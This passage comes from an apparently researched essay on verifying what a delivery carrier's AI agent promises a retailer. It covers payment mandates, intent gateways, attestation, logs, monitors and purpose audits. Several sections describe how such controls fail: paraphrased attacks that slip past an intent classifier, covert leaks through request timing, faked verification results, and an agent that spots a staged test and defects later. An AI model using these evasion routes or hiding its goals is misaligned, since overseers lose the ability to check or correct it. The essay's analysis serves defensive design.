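The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in 2025, comes closer to a declaration of scope because it deals with limits. Its specification was at version 0.2 in June 2026. The central document is a mandate, a signed record of what a user has authorised. In one example from AP2's overview, a user wants two concert tickets near the stage for no more than $1,000. The user approves these conditions in an open mandate and leaves the agent to find the tickets.

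AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the open mandate to contain the agent's public key, so that only the holder of the matching private key can use it. It also recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish the task. When the agent finds suitable tickets, the merchant signs the contents of the order. The agent then signs a closed mandate that contains a hash of that order. Open and closed mandates each come in two kinds, checkout and payment. The checkout mandate goes to the merchant, who verifies the hash and checks the order against every condition. The payment mandate goes to the companies that handle the payment, which make similar checks. If the user is present, they approve the finished order directly and no open mandate is needed.

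AP2 treats the shopping agent itself as a potential attacker. Every check must run in deterministic code, even if a language model handles the rest of the conversation, and the user's approval screen must not involve a language model at all. After a purchase, the merchant and the payment processor return signed receipts. In a dispute, matching hashes tie the receipts to the mandates and show what each party saw.

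AP2's overview lists "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action" as one of its principles. The merchant can verify the user's signed instruction, called a mandate, and rely on it as proof that the user agreed to pay on these terms. The mandate is an authorisation and contains no promise from the shopping agent about its own later conduct. The closest thing to a commitment in AP2 is the merchant's signature on the order, which signals that the merchant will fulfil it.

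Under AP2's rules, an agent that has presented an open mandate may not present another until it has received a rejection of the first, because it could otherwise approve several purchases under a single permission. An agent that ignored this rule could still sign two orders with valid signatures, and two merchants who each saw only one order would find nothing wrong.

Instead of relying on clause 2, the retailer could still use AP2 to sign an open payment mandate with a limit of 2,000 euros, and the payment companies would refuse any order above that limit. The other five clauses have no counterpart in AP2, and version 0.2 leaves delegation from one agent to another out of scope.

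### Tying a declared purpose to permitted actions

Clause 5 allows the carrier's agent to use the data only to plan these deliveries. Software can't check a purpose directly, so two research designs have it check a list of actions that the purpose requires.

*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) considers government AI agents that hand work to one another. Each handover comes with a token that records the sender, the recipient, the permitted actions, the purpose in words, an expiry time and a hash of the previous token. The token also contains a tool manifest, which lists the exact requests that each permission covers. A proxy intercepts every request the agent makes and blocks any that isn't on the list. When an agent passes work on, it can remove requests from the manifest but can't add any. For clause 1, the manifest could list only read requests to the shipping tables.

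A central authority service signs these tokens, and agents can't sign their own. The signature therefore records what the authority allowed, as in AP2, and the agent has promised nothing.

Patil's system also tries to check the purpose by comparing the wording of each subtask with the user's original instruction. The check's language classifier caught only 1.7% of malicious subtasks at first, and 88.3% after training on 190 government examples. When attackers paraphrased their requests skilfully, 20 of 23 got past the intent check. The manifest ignores wording, so paraphrasing doesn't affect it, but it can't detect the misuse of a permitted request. An agent that reads addresses to sell them makes the same requests as one that reads them to plan deliveries.

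In *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), whoever starts a session first declares its intent: a written objective, the permitted resources, the permitted types of action and any explicit prohibitions. A gateway outside the model checks each request against this declaration. Muruaga proves that declared intent can only narrow an agent's permissions. If the declared resources and action types are subsets of those the agent may already use, then its existing permissions cover every action that the intent allows. The proof needs little more than the definition of a subset. In practice, the gateway has to confirm that both subset conditions hold when the session begins.

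The proof covers actions one at a time, which leaves a gap for combinations. Muruaga's system also prohibits certain pairs of actions, such as reading confidential documents and then sending email outside the company. If the declared intent explicitly authorises both actions, it lifts the ban on that pair. A carrier's agent that declared it would read addresses and send messages to drivers could gain permission to combine the two. The system fixes these exceptions before the session starts, so the model can't add any later, but somebody has to notice them in the declaration.

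Muruaga tested the design by inserting an attacker's request directly into the agent's work, as though the attacker had taken over the model. Across 609 pairings of a task with an attack, the intent check cut successful destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0%, and successful manipulation, such as planting calendar entries, from 90.5% to 12.1%. Of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, 14 fell into the same broad class of action as the legitimate task, so the gateway couldn't distinguish them. In a separate test of ordinary usefulness, the full set of controls reduced the share of tasks that agents completed by 8.6 percentage points if a human could approve sensitive actions, and by 13.9 if not. The gateway also keeps no record of earlier actions after a session ends, so an agent can read addresses in one session and send them out in the next.

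Both designs assume that the component doing the checking can be trusted. The retailer can run a gateway in front of its own database and enforce clause 1 without the carrier's help. Clause 4 covers what happens on the carrier's computers, where the carrier would run the gateway, so the retailer would need evidence that the gateway was running and unaltered.

### From the key to the software behind it

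Any program that can read a private key can sign with it. If the carrier edits or replaces its agent, the signatures will look the same. If the carrier gives the key to ten copies of its agent, each copy could spend 2,000 euros and comply with clause 2 by its own count, while the retailer loses 20,000. Limits should therefore apply to the carrier's total, across everything that acts under its key. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is little help here, because it deliberately lets agents work together without revealing their plans or how their tools work.

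Remote attestation is a way to link a key to particular software. Attestation is hardware-signed evidence of which software is running on a machine, and in a typical design it works as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a private key into the processor or a security chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. When a protected area of the machine starts up, the hardware hashes the program it loads. This hash is the program's measurement.
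3. The program creates its own pair of keys inside the protected area, and the private one never leaves it.
4. The retailer's agent sends a fresh random number, which prevents the carrier from replaying an old answer.
5. The hardware signs the measurement, the random number and the program's public key together.
6. The retailer's agent checks the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurement with that of a version that it, or an auditor it trusts, has examined.

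If the program then signs the declaration with its new key, the retailer knows which software holds that key. This improves on an ordinary signature and partly reduces the risk that the carrier could edit its agent after an inspection. A changed program has a different measurement, and a well-designed system won't give it the old key.

How much the measurement reveals depends on what it covers. If the program downloads its prompt after it starts, the carrier can change the prompt without changing the measurement. Many agents send their requests to a model that another company hosts. Attestation of the carrier's machine then covers the code that calls the model, but not the model itself. It also doesn't cover tools on other servers, such as a route-planning service that could keep a copy of every address it receives. Even when the measurement includes the model's weights, it identifies the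 model but doesn't show what the model will do.

The retailer must either approve every new version of the carrier's program, which is slow, or accept any version that the carrier's developers sign, which requires much of the trust that attestation was supposed to replace. Copies are also a problem, because a hundred copies of a program all have the same measurement.

The carrier can also breach the declaration outside the protected area while complying inside it. Drivers need addresses, so the attested agent has to include them in the delivery plan it releases. Once the addresses reach the carrier's dispatch system, another program can sell them. Attestation would stop this only if it covered every system that handled the addresses, including the drivers' phones.

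Finally, the carrier may have physical control of the hardware. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) estimates that extracting a private key from a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that many computers use to prove their identity, costs a few tens of thousands of dollars at most. If a unit is worth 1,000 euros, as in the earlier deposit example, the carrier gains 2,000 euros by selling one batch of addresses, so the attack isn't worth it for one job but could be for dozens. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto, Berrios and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper attack, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to spy on the memory of recent Intel and AMD server processors and in some cases recovered the keys that sign attestations. Hosting the agent with a cloud company that has no stake in the deal would make such attacks harder for the carrier.

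### Proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs or relying on special hardware. For a language model, the carrier first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a hash-like value that fixes them without disclosing them. It then translates the model's arithmetic into a very large system of equations and produces a short proof that it knows weights that match the commitment and satisfy all the equations. With this proof, the retailer's agent can check that a particular output came from that model and that input.

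The obstacle is the time it takes to produce the proof. In *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024), proving one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters took a little under 15 minutes. Without a proof, a modern GPU completes such a pass in about a second or less. The proof was under 200 kilobytes and took only seconds to check. Newer provers are faster, but published demonstrations have mostly used open models much smaller than the leading ones. At the 2024 speed, an agent that made 200 such calls while planning deliveries would need up to 50 hours of proving, and clause 3 gives it until 18:00. Attestation adds little to the running time, so it is probably the more practical choice for large models despite its weaker guarantee.

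Even a free and instant proof would leave most of the declaration unproven. It would show that the committed model produced a certain delivery plan from certain inputs, but not that the carrier used the plan or that no second model was sorting the same addresses for a marketing firm.

### Whether the receiving agent can check the evidence

A language model can't reliably do the arithmetic needed to check a real signature, so the retailer's agent relies on a tool to do it. The agent's operator controls the tool, the list of trusted keys and everything else the agent sees. An operator that wanted the agent to open the database could make the tool return "valid" for every signature, and the agent would have no independent way to find out.

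The operator's ability to fake the result of the check hardly matters when the retailer runs its own agent, since the retailer would only be deceiving itself. It matters more if a hosting company runs the agent and also does business with the carrier. The false readings in Bagwell's game were random, but a dishonest operator can make the check give a false result exactly when the carrier plans to cheat. Running the check in attested hardware helps only if someone other than the agent verifies the attestation, because the operator can also fake the result of the agent's verification.

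A simpler safeguard is for the retailer to get the declaration and evidence directly from the carrier and repeat the checks on a machine that the hosting company doesn't control. It can do this because signatures are transferable. Repeating the checks before the agent grants access prevents a false report from doing harm, and repeating them afterwards can at least reveal the deception. An agent that can reach its principal only through the operator doesn't have this option.

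### The December 2026 weaknesses

All of these methods assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve. In the miniature signature above, the problem was to get from 13 back to 7. At the start of December 2026, the NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, urged operators of national security systems to switch immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on problems that should be hard even for quantum computers. A few days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute.

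The available clues point to signature schemes in wide use. In its technical advisory, the NSA tells operators to look for certain algorithms in their signatures and certificates as well as in their encryption. The list includes Ed25519 and, by implication, P-256 signatures, both of which use 256-bit elliptic curves. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already preferred larger curves and long keys for RSA, an older scheme with a different mathematical basis.

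Garrett notes that Hurst's explanation doesn't account for the advisory's treatment of 2,048-bit RSA keys. These keys also fall short of the earlier guidance, and by standard estimates they are weaker than P-256. Yet the advisory allows them in some older systems and doesn't call for operators to look for them. Browser makers are also moving away from P-256. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announces that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities that sign with P-256 keys. According to Garrett, Chrome will still trust authorities with 2,048-bit RSA keys.

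The discoveries therefore very likely affect P-256 signatures. The case that they also affect Ed25519 is weaker, since it depends mostly on the NSA's list and on the guess that the weakness affects curves of this size in general. The cost of an attack is not public, and could range from modest to more than all but a few governments can afford.

Agent systems use these schemes. Bernstein, one implementation of A2A, signs its Agent Cards with Ed25519. For merchants' orders, AP2 suggests the family of schemes that includes P-256 signatures, but it doesn't specify a curve. Attestation may be harder to repair because its keys are in hardware. Garrett notes that most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and 2,048-bit RSA, which is much slower for signing.

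The obvious replacement is ML-DSA, a signature scheme among the NIST standards that the two companies describe as unaffected. But a post-quantum design isn't automatically safe. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, another post-quantum signature scheme, though no production system was affected. Valsorda also points out that switching protects nobody until verifiers stop accepting the old keys. If the retailer's agent accepts both P-256 and ML-DSA, a forger will forge a P-256 signature.

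For most of the six clauses, a forger would have to act within the day. Clause 4 is more vulnerable because it may have to hold for years. If P-256 keys become easy to break during that time, the carrier could deny having signed the declaration, and a judge could no longer rule out forgery. The retailer can avoid this by having the carrier sign with ML-DSA from the start, or by having an independent service time-stamp the existing signature with ML-DSA while P-256 is still hard to break.

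## What a record of conduct can and cannot settle

A signature establishes what the carrier's agent promised. To check whether the agent kept that promise, the retailer needs a record of conduct, which is the sequence of the agent's actions that the retailer or a judge can examine. How much the record can settle depends on the clause.

| Clause | What would show a breach | Where the evidence is |
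|---|---|---|
| 1. Read only the shipping tables | One query to another table | The retailer's server log |
| 2. Spend at most 2,000 euros | Payments that add up to more | Payment receipts |
| 3. File a plan by 18:00 | No plan at 18:00 | The retailer's planning system |
| 4. Pass no address to anyone | A message with an address in it, or a comparison of several runs | The carrier's systems |
| 5. Use the data only for these deliveries | An action that no delivery plan needs | Mostly the carrier's systems |
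| 6. Choose routes in the retailer's interest | Choices in cases where the two companies' interests conflict | The delivery plans, plus costs that only the carrier knows |

### Promises that one record can settle

Computer scientists often describe a run of a program as a sequence of states, and a property as the set of runs that satisfy some requirement. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives exact definitions of two basic kinds of property, safety and liveness.

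A safety property rules out some "bad thing". Formally, P is a safety property if every run that violates P has a finite opening part that no continuation can turn into a run that satisfies P. In clause 1, the bad thing is a query to another table. Once the agent has queried the payroll table, nothing it does later can undo the violation, and the retailer can point to the query in its log.

A liveness property requires some "good thing" to happen eventually. P is a liveness property if every finite opening part of a run can be continued so that the whole run is in P. Clause 3 would be a liveness property if it said only that the agent will file a delivery plan. However long the retailer had waited, the plan could still arrive, so no finite record could establish a breach. The deadline makes the clause a safety property, because once a record runs past 18:00 without a plan, nothing that happens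 later can satisfy the clause.

Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, if an agent promises to file a plan and to read only the shipping tables until then, the limit on reading is the safety part and the filing is the liveness part. This suggests checking each promise in a declaration for a part that the agent could put off forever, and giving that part a deadline.

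Clause 2 is also a safety property, but checking it requires a running total. A payment of 300 euros is fine after 1,500 euros of spending and a breach after 1,800. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives a similar example. An agent repairing a failed software release may select unreviewed code, record a review of it and direct customer traffic to it, but the review must come before the traffic. A simple list of permitted actions can't enforce that order because it doesn't take earlier actions into account.

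Zhu and Wang tested a checker that tracks the task's history and current state. It let through no forbidden outcomes in 48 cases where the agent had drifted from its task, and it completed all 48 matching legitimate cases. A rival checker that checked the sequence of actions missed 11 cases because the violations depended on details outside that sequence, such as resource limits or out-of-date information. A record for clause 2 therefore has to include the amount and time of each payment as well as the fact that the agent paid.

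A running total can also fail if two payments arrive together. A checker that has counted neither of two 1,500-euro payments can approve both, even if their total exceeds the limit. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a one-time payment permission against this kind of error in *From Intent to Execution Grant*. In each of 100 trials, they sent 32 simultaneous requests to use the same permission, and exactly one succeeded.

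### What a monitor can enforce

The same distinction determines what a monitor can do while the agent is still running. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* studies monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor has access only to the steps so far, so it can enforce a rule only if the rule judges each run on its own, no continuation can make an unacceptable partial run acceptable, and every violation shows up after a finite number of steps. Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties, so these monitors cannot enforce any other kind of rule.

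A monitor also can't enforce some safety properties. It can detect at 18:00 that the plan is missing, but it can't stop time from passing. Schneider makes this point about a rule that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a fixed number of seconds. If the rule counted program steps instead, the monitor could enforce it by halting the program before the limit. That would be little use to the retailer, which would have a halted agent and no plan. Schneider also describes a rule that a seller who has taken payment may do nothing except provide the service, which the seller can follow by doing nothing at all.

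Halting an agent can cause a breach. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) gives the example of a personal assistant agent that pays a holding deposit on a flat. The letting agency's agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor correctly ends the process, and the user loses the deposit. Bhatia and Neuman argue that the system should have let the user choose which loss to accept. Similarly, a monitor that halts the carrier's agent at 17:50 for a forbidden query protects clause 1 but can cause a breach of clause 3. The declaration should specify whether a halt excuses a late plan.

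### Sending an address and leaking one

On a narrow reading, clause 4 forbids messages that contain a customer's address. Schneider shows how a monitor with only two states can track a similar rule, which bans sending messages after reading a file. The monitor allows everything until the first read, then rejects every send. One complete record is enough to settle whether the agent broke the rule, provided the definition of "send" covers every way of getting a message out. Schneider warns that some of these ways may be buried deep in the system.

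The retailer ultimately wants nobody else to learn the addresses, and an agent can reveal one without sending it. Suppose the carrier's agent publishes van departure times on a web page, and one van leaves at 09:17. Bad traffic may have delayed the van, or the agent may be telling an accomplice that the customer lives at number 17. The day's record is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing what the agent would have done if the customer had lived at number 23. If the van would then have left at 09:23, with everything else unchanged, the departure time carries information about the address.

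Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, developed a general theory of requirements like this. They call the record of one run a trace. An ordinary property sorts traces one at a time, so it is a set of traces. A hyperproperty sorts whole systems according to all the traces they could produce, so it is a set of sets of traces. One example, observational determinism, applies to a system with the set of possible traces T:

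for all t and t′ in T, if t[0] =ᴸ t′[0], then t ≈ᴸ t′

Here t[0] is the first state of trace t, and the L means an outsider can't tell the two sides apart. Two runs that look the same to an outsider at the start must keep looking the same. A run for number 17 with a 09:17 departure and a run for number 23 with a 09:23 departure together break this rule, though neither does alone.

A record of real deliveries contains only what happened, so someone has to do the second run as an experiment. They need the carrier's program and a copy of the data with one house number changed. If the agent uses a language model that makes random choices, they also need to repeat the runs many times to tell a leak from chance.

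Clarkson and Schneider point out that an agent that does only some of the things a compliant agent might do will still comply with an ordinary property, but may break a requirement not to leak secrets. For example, a program that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit has the same possible outputs whatever the secret is, but a narrower version that always outputs the secret bit reveals it. A retailer that has approved the carrier's agent therefore can't assume that a more restricted version is equally safe. A promise about an average over all of an agent's runs is also a hyperproperty, so one slow response doesn't show that an agent has broken a promise to respond within a second on average.

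A complete ban on information flow would make the carrier's job impossible, since anyone in the street can see where a van stops. Clause 4 therefore has to list the permitted flows, such as addresses to drivers. A monitor could enforce a cruder rule, such as barring the agent from sending anything after it reads the tables, but then the drivers wouldn't get their addresses.

Some leaks will remain possible. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticOS*, propose an operating system that gives an agent only the abilities listed in a manifest it submits beforehand. They acknowledge that an agent could still encode information in the timing of its requests, the length of its outputs, whether it makes a request, or its choice among acceptable wordings. Their design would send requests in batches and pad outputs to standard sizes, which would reduce how much an agent can leak this way.

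Identifying one address among 30 million takes about 25 bits. If each of 100 daily departure times carries 5 bits, the agent can leak about 20 addresses a day, so leaking a list of 10,000 would take about 500 days. A carrier that wants to sell the whole list is more likely to export it as a file.

The retailer would struggle to detect even that. Its servers record what the agent read, but the addresses are then on the carrier's systems, where the retailer can't see any of the outgoing channels. A complete record might settle the narrow reading of clause 4, but the carrier holds that record.

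### What the parties know and what a judge can check

The retailer can get some evidence by adding an invented customer to the data, with an address the retailer controls. If a marketing catalogue arrives there, someone has leaked the list. The retailer knows that it gave the address only to the carrier, but a judge doesn't, and the carrier can reply that the retailer's own staff may have sold the list.

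Economists call a fact like this observable but not verifiable. Oliver Hart and John Moore made the distinction central to contract theory with *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988). In their model, a buyer and a seller both learn what the goods are worth and what they cost to produce, but neither can prove these figures to a court, so a court could not enforce a contract that made the price depend on them.

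Different penalties require different kinds of evidence. The retailer can stop dealing with the carrier based on what it has seen, but a judge needs proof to order a deposit forfeited. Suppose the retailer would notice 60% of leaks but could prove only 15%, with a 5% rate of false findings in both cases. The deposit would have to be 20 units, as with the poor judge earlier. The threat of ending the relationship would be enough if the parties expected a run of about three jobs, compared with 21 if the retailer acted only on leaks it could prove. This threat doesn't automatically extend to other retailers, because they can't check the accusation either.

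A tamper-evident log can turn some of what only the carrier sees into evidence for a judge. In *Proof of Execution* (2026), Rhodes and Kang, who work for the software company AlphaBitCore, describe a design that separates four jobs. The agent proposes an action, a gateway allows or refuses it and signs the decision, another component carries out allowed actions, and a recorder signs an entry that includes the hash of the previous entry. Changing an old entry therefore breaks its link to the next one.

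Anyone with the log can then run a validator. It checks that the contract was in force, that every action with an effect had permission, and that no effect followed a refusal. It also checks that the chain is unbroken and that the recorded inputs match those needed to replay the run. In tests, Rhodes and Kang bypassed the gateway 10,000 times and altered, reordered or deleted entries another 10,000 times. The validator rejected all of these logs and accepted all the unaltered ones. Rhodes and Kang note that this follows from the design, so the tests confirm that the mechanism works but provide little evidence about determined attackers. Logging added about 2.7 milliseconds to each run.

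Rhodes and Kang also prove a limit on the probability that the validator accepts a misleading log. Apart from a negligible chance that someone breaks the cryptography, the limit is the sum of three probabilities: that an action escapes the log, that the agent used an undeclared input, and that the recorder's clock fails. All three depend on how well the operator runs the system. The first falls if only one component has the credentials to change anything and that component must log each action before performing it.

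The proof assumes that whoever runs the gateway and recorder is honest. If the carrier runs both, it can omit the sale of the addresses, or rewrite the whole chain and sign it again. The retailer can make rewriting harder by collecting the latest hash every few minutes, but this won't reveal an omission. An employee who photographs the address list also leaves no entry in the log. The log's value as evidence for clause 4 therefore depends on how independent its operator is and which systems it covers.

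### Auditing a purpose

Clause 5 limits what the data may be used for, but even a perfect log lists only actions, so someone still has to decide what each action was for. Tschantz, Datta and Wing, in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, argue that an action is for a purpose if and only if it is part of a plan for achieving that purpose as well as possible. In a survey, this account matched how people use the word "purpose" much better than an older account, which requires the action to improve the outcome.

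To apply the account, an auditor models the situation as a set of states and possible actions, with a probability for each result and a score for how well each step serves the purpose. A program works out the best plans and discards any that contain unnecessary steps. The auditor then checks whether an agent following one of the remaining plans could have produced the log.

The paper's main example is a hospital physician who sends a patient's X-ray to a private practice that the physician owns. The rules allow this only for treatment. In the model, 90% of X-rays are clear enough for the physician to diagnose immediately, and the rest require the practice's help. A diagnosis scores 12 before any reduction for delay. If each step of delay reduces the score by 10%, diagnosing a clear X-ray immediately scores 10.8, while sending it away first scores 9.72. If a log shows that the physician sent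 a clear X-ray to the practice, the physician broke the rules, because no best plan for treatment includes that step.

If the X-ray was unclear, the audit is inconclusive, because sending the X-ray was right for the patient and also earned the practice a fee. Tschantz and colleagues consider it practically impossible to prove that someone acted only for a permitted purpose, since some other purpose will nearly always fit the same actions.

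If the carrier read the order histories of customers who aren't expecting a delivery, that would be good evidence of a breach, because planning these deliveries doesn't require it. Reading today's addresses wouldn't show whether the carrier had kept its commitment or broken it. When the commitment is a ban on a specific purpose, such as marketing, the log can show compliance. If the log doesn't fit any best plan for marketing, the auditor can conclude that the agent wasn't acting for marketing. The retailer might therefore add explicit bans on the uses it fears most, though the audit would still need a log of what happened on the carrier's systems.

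The method also assumes that agents plan well. A follow-up paper by Tschantz, Datta and Wing, *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, lists failing to find the best plan among the innocent reasons an agent might fail an audit, along with understanding the situation differently from the auditor. A language-model agent that clumsily read the same table twice would look guilty. A failed audit is better treated as a reason to investigate than as grounds for forfeiting a deposit.

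The follow-up paper also covers how an auditor can tell whether an agent used information it was entitled to see. Suppose an advertising network knows each visitor's gender but has promised not to use it for marketing. One advertisement scores 9 with women and 3 with men, another scores the reverse, and a third scores 7 with everybody. With equal numbers of men and women, the first two would each average 6, so a network that ignored gender would always show the third. Showing the first to a woman after looking up her gender is evidence of a breach.

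Showing the third advertisement proves less, because the network might have chosen it in return for a secret payment. Tschantz and colleagues therefore offer two definitions of compliance. The "cognitive" one concerns how the agent actually chose, and the "behaviorist" one only requires its actions to match those of an agent that chose properly. Auditors can test only the behaviorist definition, and the network could pass that test for every visitor while still using their gender. For example, if the third advertisement came in two equally good versions, the network could show one to women and the other to men. An auditor could detect this only by comparing visitors, just as detecting the coded departure times takes two runs.

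### Why good conduct doesn't reveal a goal

Clause 6 promises that the agent will choose routes in the retailer's interest. It forbids no particular route, so a breach depends on what the agent is trying to achieve. Suppose each job offers two routes, with these invented figures in euros:

| Type of job | North: retailer's cost | North: carrier's profit | South: retailer's cost | South: carrier's profit |
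|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 300 | 90 | 340 | 60 |
| Revealing | 300 | 60 | 340 | 90 |

An agent that minimises the retailer's cost always goes north. One that maximises the carrier's profit goes north on ordinary jobs and south only on revealing ones, so we can't tell the two apart from a record of ordinary jobs, however long it is.

*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) describes the general problem of inferring an agent's reward function, the quantity it tries to maximise, from its behaviour. Many reward functions fit any given behaviour. One that assigns zero to everything always fits, because it makes every action equally good.

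Joar Skalse and colleagues, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), worked out which differences between reward functions remain undetectable even with unlimited data. These differences may be harmless if the observer only wants to predict what the agent will do in its current situation, because the reward functions that fit the data all lead to the same behaviour there. They can matter a great deal if the observer wants to predict what the agent will do when its situation changes, for example when the carrier opens a depot on the southern route.

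The value of a clean record depends on how many revealing jobs it contains. Suppose the retailer is initially 90% sure that the agent has the honest goal, and the agent then completes 200 jobs without a fault. Suppose also that each job has a 1% chance of being a revealing one, and that an agent with the carrier's goal always turns south on those jobs and gets caught. The chance that such an agent would have a clean record is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.134. By Bayes' rule, the retailer's confidence rises to

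0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.134) ≈ 0.985

If the retailer knows that none of the jobs was revealing, its confidence stays at 0.9, because both kinds of agent were certain to have a clean record.

The figure of 0.985 is probably too high. If the dishonest agent turned south on only one revealing job in ten, confidence would rise only to about 0.917. The retailer could learn faster by staging a revealing job itself. If a dishonest agent would fail that test 90% of the time, one pass would raise confidence from 0.9 to about 0.989, more than the 200 ordinary jobs did. But an agent that recognised the test could pass it and turn south later.

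Restricting the agent's tools doesn't solve the problem either. Zhao and colleagues use the term "intent drift" for a mismatch between the manifest an agent submits and what it is trying to do, as when an agent claims to analyse data but scans the network for passwords. They accept that no analysis can rule this out for arbitrary programs. Their proposed defences include a restricted programming language, refusing unrecognised requests by default, close monitoring and human approval for actions with outside effects. These make it harder for an agent to pursue an undeclared aim that requires undeclared actions. They do little for clause 6, because the southern route uses the same permitted request as the northern one. Unless the carrier can offer other evidence of its agent's goal, the retailer has to rely on revealing cases or replace the clause with a limit on cost.

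### Messages defined by beliefs or by promises

Researchers who designed languages for software agents in the 1990s argued over a similar problem. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, defined messages by the sender's mental states. To "inform" another agent of something, the sender had to believe it and believe that the receiver had no view on it yet. The purpose of the message was to make the receiver believe it too.

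Singh objected in *Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles* (1998) that nobody outside an agent can check what it believes, so nobody can test whether it follows the FIPA standard. The standard also assumed that agents are sincere, which is a poor assumption when they belong to competing companies. Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. Fornara and Colombetti later did this in their language, where informing someone of a future action amounts to promising it.

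In *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (1998) and a longer paper in 2000, Michael Wooldridge agreed that nobody could verify compliance with FIPA's definitions, but didn't reject mental terms altogether. Wooldridge thought the problem was that FIPA gave no rule for deciding which beliefs a given program has. One possible rule is that a program knows a statement if the statement is true in every situation compatible with the program's current internal state. An observer with the program's code can then, at least in principle, check whether the program sends only messages it knows to be true.

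Wooldridge's reply depends on having the code, and there is no generally accepted rule for reading an agent's beliefs from the weights of its language model. Public commitments are therefore the better basis for clause 3, since the retailer can check for the plan at 18:00 without knowing what the agent believed. However, this check misses useful information about why a plan wasn't filed. An agent whose server crashed at 17:55 and one that never meant to file a plan leave the same gap in the record, but the retailer has more reason to deal with the first one again.

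### The argument over "verified intent"

In November 2026, Bhatia and Neuman raised a closely related objection to current security systems, some of which claim to verify that an agent's action matches what its user wanted. They call this a category error. Their argument has five steps:

1. A check on a proposed action can ask whether the action follows the rules, such as a spending limit, or whether it does what the user wanted.
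2. Whether it follows the rules has a definite answer, which anyone can confirm afterwards.
3. What the user wanted has no formal definition, so there is nothing definite to compare the action with.
4. Later feedback can't fill this gap, because it depends heavily on how things turned out and measures what users will tolerate.
5. The word "verified" implies that someone has confirmed a claim to be true.

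The paper concludes that systems should report a pass or fail for the rules and a separate, explicitly uncertain estimate for the user's intent. The argument would apply even if the agent's behaviour were perfectly predictable, so it doesn't rely on the theorem that no program can answer every question about the behaviour of arbitrary programs.

Bhatia and Neuman also criticize Verifiable Intent, Mastercard and Google's standard for purchases by AI agents. They concede that its engineering is sound, since it ties a purchase to limits on the amount, merchant and time, and doesn't claim to enforce open-ended instructions. But they object that its name may lead auditors and users to believe it enforces them.

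The best reply is that designers can define intent. Wu and colleagues check each proposed action against a structured statement of what the user has approved, and say explicitly that this doesn't show the statement captures what the user meant. In Zhu and Wang's system, goals written in ordinary language carry no authority, and the user or a trusted service has to approve a structured version first. Both papers appeared shortly before Bhatia and Neuman's, so neither is a direct response. But they show that "this action matches the declared intent" can be as definite as a spending limit, even though no check on the action can settle whether the user declared the right thing.

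The phrase "category error" also seems too strong. An estimate that an action is 90% likely to match the user's intent makes sense only if there is a fact about whether it does. Bhatia and Neuman recommend such estimates, so their argument better supports the claim that no decisive test exists. The lack of a test is still a serious problem, because they admit that nobody can check whether estimates of 90% are right nine times out of ten.

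Bhatia and Neuman add that such an estimate loses its meaning when one company passes it to another without the evidence behind it. If the carrier's system reports 97% confidence that its routes serve the retailer, the retailer can't reconstruct the figure, and asking for the evidence may mean asking for the carrier's internal records. They argue that a score without evidence is worse than no score if the receiver trusts it, because it looks checkable.

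Their argument concerns what a human user wants, whereas clause 6 concerns the goal of the carrier's agent. An agent's goal may be easier to investigate than a user's intent, because the carrier can do things with its agent that nobody can do with a user. It can copy the agent, run it on thousands of invented jobs in which the two companies' interests conflict, and let an auditor examine its internal workings.

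## Preventing or penalising a breach

A server log can prove that the carrier's agent read the payroll table, but by then the agent has the data. A declaration is more reliable if a breach can be prevented or penalised. A technical barrier can make a breach impossible, a program that holds the carrier's money can make it costly without a court case, and the law can make the carrier liable for the retailer's loss. How well each works depends on the clause.

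| Clause | Making a breach impossible | Making it costly automatically | Making the carrier liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read only the shipping tables | Yes, with a gateway that the retailer runs | Yes, using the server log | Yes, but the loss may be hard to value |
| 2. Spend at most 2,000 euros | Yes, if every payment passes through one checkpoint | Yes, using payment receipts | Yes, and the loss is easy to calculate |
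| 3. File a plan by 18:00 | No | Yes, if someone reliable reports whether the plan arrived | Yes |
| 4. Pass no address to anyone | Only while the addresses stay inside a controlled system | Rarely, because few leaks leave proof | Yes, if the retailer can prove the leak |

Clause 3 has to rely on money or the law, because blocking an agent's actions can't produce a plan.

### Smart contracts

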